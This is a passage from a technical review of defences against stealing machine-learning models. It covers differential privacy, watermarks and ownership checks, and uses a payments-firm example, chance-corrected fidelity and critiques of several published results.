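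Wen and colleagues tested an attacker who imitates the structure of ordinary graphs, but their results are inconsistent. One table shows the copy's accuracy on MUTAG rising to 61.5%. Another shows it falling to 52.2%, or to 57.3% if the attacker knows the architecture. An attacker who did worse by imitating ordinary graphs would go back to the original attack, so the lower figures are not evidence of robustness.

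The paper also proves a lower bound on how much worse the copy must be than the original model:

extra loss ≥ (average damage to the attacker's answers) − 2M · TV,

where M is the largest possible loss. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the attacker's graphs look like ordinary ones and 1 if the two kinds never overlap. The bound is useless when the gate works well. Suppose the gate averages 0.9 for the attacker's graphs and 0.06 for ordinary ones. TV must then be at least 0.84, so the theorem subtracts at least 1.68M, while the damage can be at most about 0.9M. The result is negative, and a negative lower bound guarantees nothing.

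Wen and colleagues did not compare GraphRP with ADAGE, because ADAGE must keep a record for each customer and GraphRP does not. The two also protect different kinds of model. Only ADAGE is currently available for the payments firm, which classifies accounts in one large graph. ADAGE's penalties would fall on the firm's largest customers.

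## Testing a claimed defence and combining it with others

Studies of defences such as ADAGE and GraphRP use different attackers, query budgets and measures of success, which makes their results hard to compare. An owner can avoid the most common errors by testing a defence in this order:

1. Name the secret and, for any DP claim, the neighbouring relation. This catches claims about the wrong secret, such as the claim that PrivGNN is robust to model stealing.
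2. State ε and δ, and whether they cover the trained weights, the answers or both. A noise level alone is not enough. This catches budgets too large to protect anyone, and guarantees for the weights of a model whose server still reads the true edges.
3. Measure fidelity and surrogate accuracy at several query budgets, from about 100 queries up to the most that a customer may send. Compare the copy with the model's labels before any noise as well as with the answers that customers receive. This catches defences that only delay a thief. It also catches flipped labels that lower the measured fidelity of a perfect copy.
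4. Tell the attacker how the defence works and let them adapt. They might average near-copies of a query, ignore distorted probabilities or open several accounts. This catches protection that depends on a clumsy attack, a likely reason for the low extraction scores reported for monitoring-based differential privacy.
5. Attack an undefended model of equal accuracy with the same queries. This catches defences that hinder copying only by making the model worse.

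### A surrogate that needs no queries

Noise can make a model give its most common answer more often. Suppose the payments firm trains its model with so much noise that the model labels 900 of 1,000 test accounts legitimate. A surrogate that labels every account legitimate would have 90% fidelity, even if its owner never queried the model.

A chance-corrected score exposes this. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is

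κ = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

where F is the fidelity and F₀ is the agreement expected from the label frequencies alone. To find F₀, multiply the target's share of each label by the surrogate's share of the same label and add the products. The constant surrogate has F₀ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so κ is 0. A perfect copy has a κ of 1.

| Surrogate | Accounts it labels as fraud | Target's 100 fraud labels it reproduces | Fidelity | κ |
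|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "legitimate" | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| "Fraud" for a random 10% | 100 | 10 | 82% | 0 |
| Mediocre copy | 100 | 50 | 90% | 0.44 |
| Good copy | 100 | 80 | 96% | 0.78 |

The constant surrogate and the mediocre copy have the same fidelity, but only the copy would help a fraudster.

Without this correction, a tester might conclude that a useful defence had backfired. Suppose the model without noise labels 60% of the test accounts legitimate, and a copy with the same label frequencies reaches 85% fidelity and a κ of 0.69. With noise, the target labels 90% of the accounts legitimate, and a new copy with matching frequencies reaches 92% fidelity but a κ of only 0.56. Fidelity rises by 7 points although the new copy captures less of what distinguishes one account from another. A shift towards common labels might also explain part of the rise in agreement that ML-Doctor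 found on CelebA.

Kappa doesn't remove the agreement that arises because both models are right. If the two labels are equally common, two unrelated models that are each 95% accurate have a κ of about 0.8 or more, so the tester still needs the baseline from an independently trained model.

### An undefended model of equal accuracy

Suppose the firm's ordinary model is 90% accurate and a thief's copy reaches 86% fidelity. After private training, the model is 80% accurate and the copy reaches 78% fidelity. The noise seems to have lowered the copy's fidelity by 8 points.

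To check this, the firm can weaken an ordinary model until it is also 80% accurate and then attack it with the same queries. If fidelity is again about 78%, the noise gave no special protection against copying, but if it is 85%, the noise did hinder the thief. Trieu and colleagues could not make this comparison in their edge-computing study because they did not attack an undefended model.

The result may depend on how the firm weakens the ordinary model. Training on less data tends to increase overfitting, while stopping training early tends to reduce it. ML-Doctor associates overfitting with models that are harder to copy. Testing both versions would show how much the choice of method matters.

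Each defence in a comparison also needs to be well tuned. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) compared DP-SGD with five defences that have no formal guarantee. All the models were at least 88% accurate on CIFAR-10. Earlier studies had favoured such defences, but they had tuned DP-SGD poorly. With careful tuning, DP-SGD gave better privacy than all five. The study concerns membership inference, but poor tuning could distort a test of extraction in the same way.

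### Watermarks and other ownership checks

Since DP doesn't prevent copying, an owner may also want to prove that a suspect model is a copy. In their benchmark, Zhao and colleagues classify ownership checks separately from defences that limit the information in a model's answers. Some of these checks rely on the model memorising unusual examples, and private training discourages such memorisation.

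Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, combined DP-SGD at ε = 3 with three ownership checks:

- For a watermark, the owner adds 100 unrelated images with random labels to the training data, such as traffic signs in a collection of animals and vehicles. A model that reproduces those labels probably comes from the owner.
- For radioactive data, the owner makes subtle changes to 10% of the training images. A model trained on them makes smaller errors on the changed images than on the originals. The researchers required a score of at least 0.01 for this difference.
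- Dataset inference leaves training unchanged. It tests whether the owner's training images lie unusually far from the suspicious model's decision boundary.

| Dataset | Watermark labels reproduced, without / with DP | Radioactive-data score, without / with DP | Model accuracy with DP alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97% / 36% | 0.284 / 0.091 | 98% |
| FMNIST (clothing) | 99% / 30% | 0.191 / 0.11 | 86% |
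| CIFAR-10 | 97% / 12% | 0.202 / 0.19 | 38% |

Dataset inference was unaffected. Radioactive data still worked, probably because many slightly altered images push the model in the same direction, so no single image needs to have a large effect.

The watermark failed the researchers' criterion, which allowed a drop of at most 30 points, but it would still be strong evidence on MNIST and FMNIST. With ten classes, an unrelated model should match about 10 of the 100 random labels. By the paper's verification formula, the chance of matching at least 36 is about 3 in a trillion, and the chance of matching at least 30 is about 1 in 40 million. The chance of matching at least 12 is about 30%, so the watermark is not good evidence on CIFAR-10.

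These figures are for the owner's model, and a thief's copy may reproduce fewer of the labels. *VeriDIP* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that watermarks of this type can fail to survive extraction even without DP.

Szyller and Asokan recovered much of the watermark by using ordinary training for the 100 watermark images and DP-SGD for everything else. The share of watermark labels the model reproduced rose to 97% on MNIST, 99% on FMNIST and 67% on CIFAR-10. They question whether the resulting model is still differentially private. The guarantee should still hold for the private records if the owner chooses the watermark images independently of them. Each ordinary training step then uses only the current weights and the watermark images, which aren't private, so it counts as post-processing.

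Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose a rule for predicting such conflicts: a defence fails if a later one removes the weakness it relies on or overwrites its changes. The rule was right for 27 of the 30 new combinations they tested. It wrongly predicts a conflict between DP-SGD and radioactive data, whose altered images are not unusual enough for DP-SGD to suppress.

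The rule favours adding a watermark after private training. In the version Duddu and colleagues tested, the service deliberately returns a wrong label for 0.2% of queries, so a copy that learns those labels can be identified. Copies of a clothing classifier reproduced all of the wrong labels, both without DP and at ε = 1.36. Copies of a model that classifies faces by age reproduced 78% without DP and 79% at ε = 2.89.

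For the payments firm, this watermark would mean one wrong answer in every 500. It would also usually miss the attack that copies a GNN from 100 labels, because a thief who sends 100 queries has an 18% chance of receiving at least one marked answer.

### Ownership checks can accuse the innocent

Dataset inference still worked after DP training, but it can also wrongly identify an honest competitor's model as stolen. Szyller and Asokan split the CIFAR-10 training images into two random halves and trained a separate model on each. The check wrongly flagged the second model as a copy of the first with a p-value of 10⁻¹², meaning that an unrelated model supposedly had a one-in-a-trillion chance of looking at least this suspicious. Two payments firms that bought data from the same supplier could face the same problem. Tests of an ownership check should therefore include independent models trained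 on similar data.

VeriDIP uses membership inference as proof of ownership. If a suspect model behaves as though it was trained on the owner's private records, it is probably a copy. DP limits the signal that this check needs, so protecting the training data conflicts with proving ownership. At ε = 0.1, the check failed for every model. At ε = 0.5 and 1, it identified all the working copies, but the owner sometimes had to reveal more private records to prove the theft. For an extracted model trained on health data, the owner had to reveal 28 records without DP, 55 at ε = 1 and 175 at ε = 0.5.

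The stated privacy budgets are doubtful, however. Hu and colleagues report 84.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, while Szyller and Asokan's model reached only 38% at ε = 3. Hu and colleagues also describe clipping "batch gradients", whereas DP-SGD must clip each example's gradient separately.

The check gives another reason for doubt. Consider a test that uses five records and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 unrelated models. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, it can correctly identify at most about 14 in 10,000 models trained on those records. Yet Hu and colleagues report a p-value of about 1 in 10,000 from five records for their CIFAR-10 model. The attackers in their study also held 40% of the owner's training data, and the guarantee does not cover what a copy learns directly from those records.

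A thief might also use DP to hide the origin of stolen training data. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025) tested its ownership check on models trained with DP-SGD, and all four p-values stayed at 0.01 or below. But the models were trained with ε = 50, which is too large for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

### Making counterfactual explanations private

An owner can also apply DP to the explanations that accompany a model's answers. In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) applied it to counterfactual explanations, which are similar inputs that would receive a different answer. They trained the generator, the neural network that produces the explanations, with clipping and a noise multiplier of 3, but trained the target model without DP.

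The attacker sent between 50 and 1,000 random queries and trained a small network to imitate the target's probabilities. The table gives the copy's agreement with the target. Where it shows a range, agreement generally rose with the number of queries.

| Dataset | No explanations | Ordinary explanations | Private explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicants | 57–79% | 83–87% with 50–200 queries | 60–83% |
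| Card fraud | 60–81% | 90% with 100 queries | 63–82% |
| Housing | 59–75% | About 79% with 1,000 queries | 59–68% |

Private explanations removed most of the advantage the attacker gained from having explanations. On the loan data, the attacker needed up to 1,000 queries to reach 83% agreement, compared with 50 to 100 with ordinary explanations. On the housing data, the attacker did worse with private explanations than with none. An attacker who noticed this could ignore the explanations and reach 75% instead of 68%, which would reduce the protection from 11 points to about 4.

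The explanations lost quality on two of the three datasets. On the loan data, following an explanation raised the model's probability for the desired answer by an average of 0.24 without the noise and 0.12 with it. The average gain fell from 0.70 to 0.45 on the card fraud data and rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.68, on the housing data.

The researchers also measured how closely each explanation matched the training data, with lower scores meaning a closer match. On the loan data, ordinary explanations scored 8.6, private ones 15.7 and the attacker's random queries 15.6. The private explanations therefore resembled real applicants no more than the random queries did. That explains why they helped the attacker so little, but an explanation is also less useful if it describes an applicant who is unlikely to exist.

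The experiment doesn't establish a DP guarantee, and the paper reports no ε or δ. The generator learned from a second network, the discriminator, which was trained on real records without added noise. One record could influence the discriminator and, through it, every later step of the generator's training, so clipping the generator's gradients does not by itself limit that record's effect.

The agreement figures also need to be compared with a baseline surrogate that always gives the most common answer. About 93% of the loan applicants were good payers, and 99.8% of the card transactions were legitimate. The researchers do not report whether they balanced the test data. If they kept these proportions, the baseline would probably beat every copy in the table for those two datasets. If they balanced the data, it would score about 50%.

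The housing data avoid this problem because the two answers are equally common. In Ezzeddine and colleagues' 2025 study, after 50 queries, the strongest noise in the explanations reduced agreement from 70% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. After 1,000 queries, it reduced agreement to the 72% already mentioned, and κ fell from about 0.60 to 0.44. But the study did not test an attacker who ignored the explanations. Such an attacker reached 75% on the same data in 2024, so the drop to 72% may overstate the protection.

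The 2025 study also combined private explanations with private training of the model. With the lowest noise level in the model, the highest agreement on the housing data was 76% with ordinary explanations and 70% with private ones. However, the explanations became much less realistic, as their mismatch with the training data rose from 0.11 with no noise to 3.29 with the lowest noise level in the model and the highest in the generator.

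In a second task, the model had to tell from brain-wave recordings whether a person's eyes were open. Training with the strongest noise lowered its accuracy from 94% to 85% and its recall from 90% to 66%. Ezzeddine and colleagues did not attack an ordinary model with 85% accuracy for comparison, so any fall in agreement might be due to the model's lower accuracy alone.

### Matching the measure to the secret

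No measure in the table prevents copying. Proof of ownership only helps after a theft, as *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* points out for watermarks in embeddings. *CITED* offers ownership checks for GNNs that work with both embeddings and labels.

| Secret | Measure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model's function | Query limits and identity checks to slow copying, and a watermark or other ownership check to help prove it | Limits hinder large customers. A watermark in the answers makes about 1 in 500 wrong. |
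| Training records | DP training, at node level for a GNN, with protection for the answers if the server reads private records | Accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points in Duddu and colleagues' image tests, and by more for node-level GNNs. Watermarks that rely on memorised examples become weaker. |
| Edges | Edge-level DP that covers the answers, such as ProGAP's stored noisy sums | Accuracy fell by 1.6 to 17.1 points at ε = 1. The stored sums go out of date, and each update uses more of the budget. |
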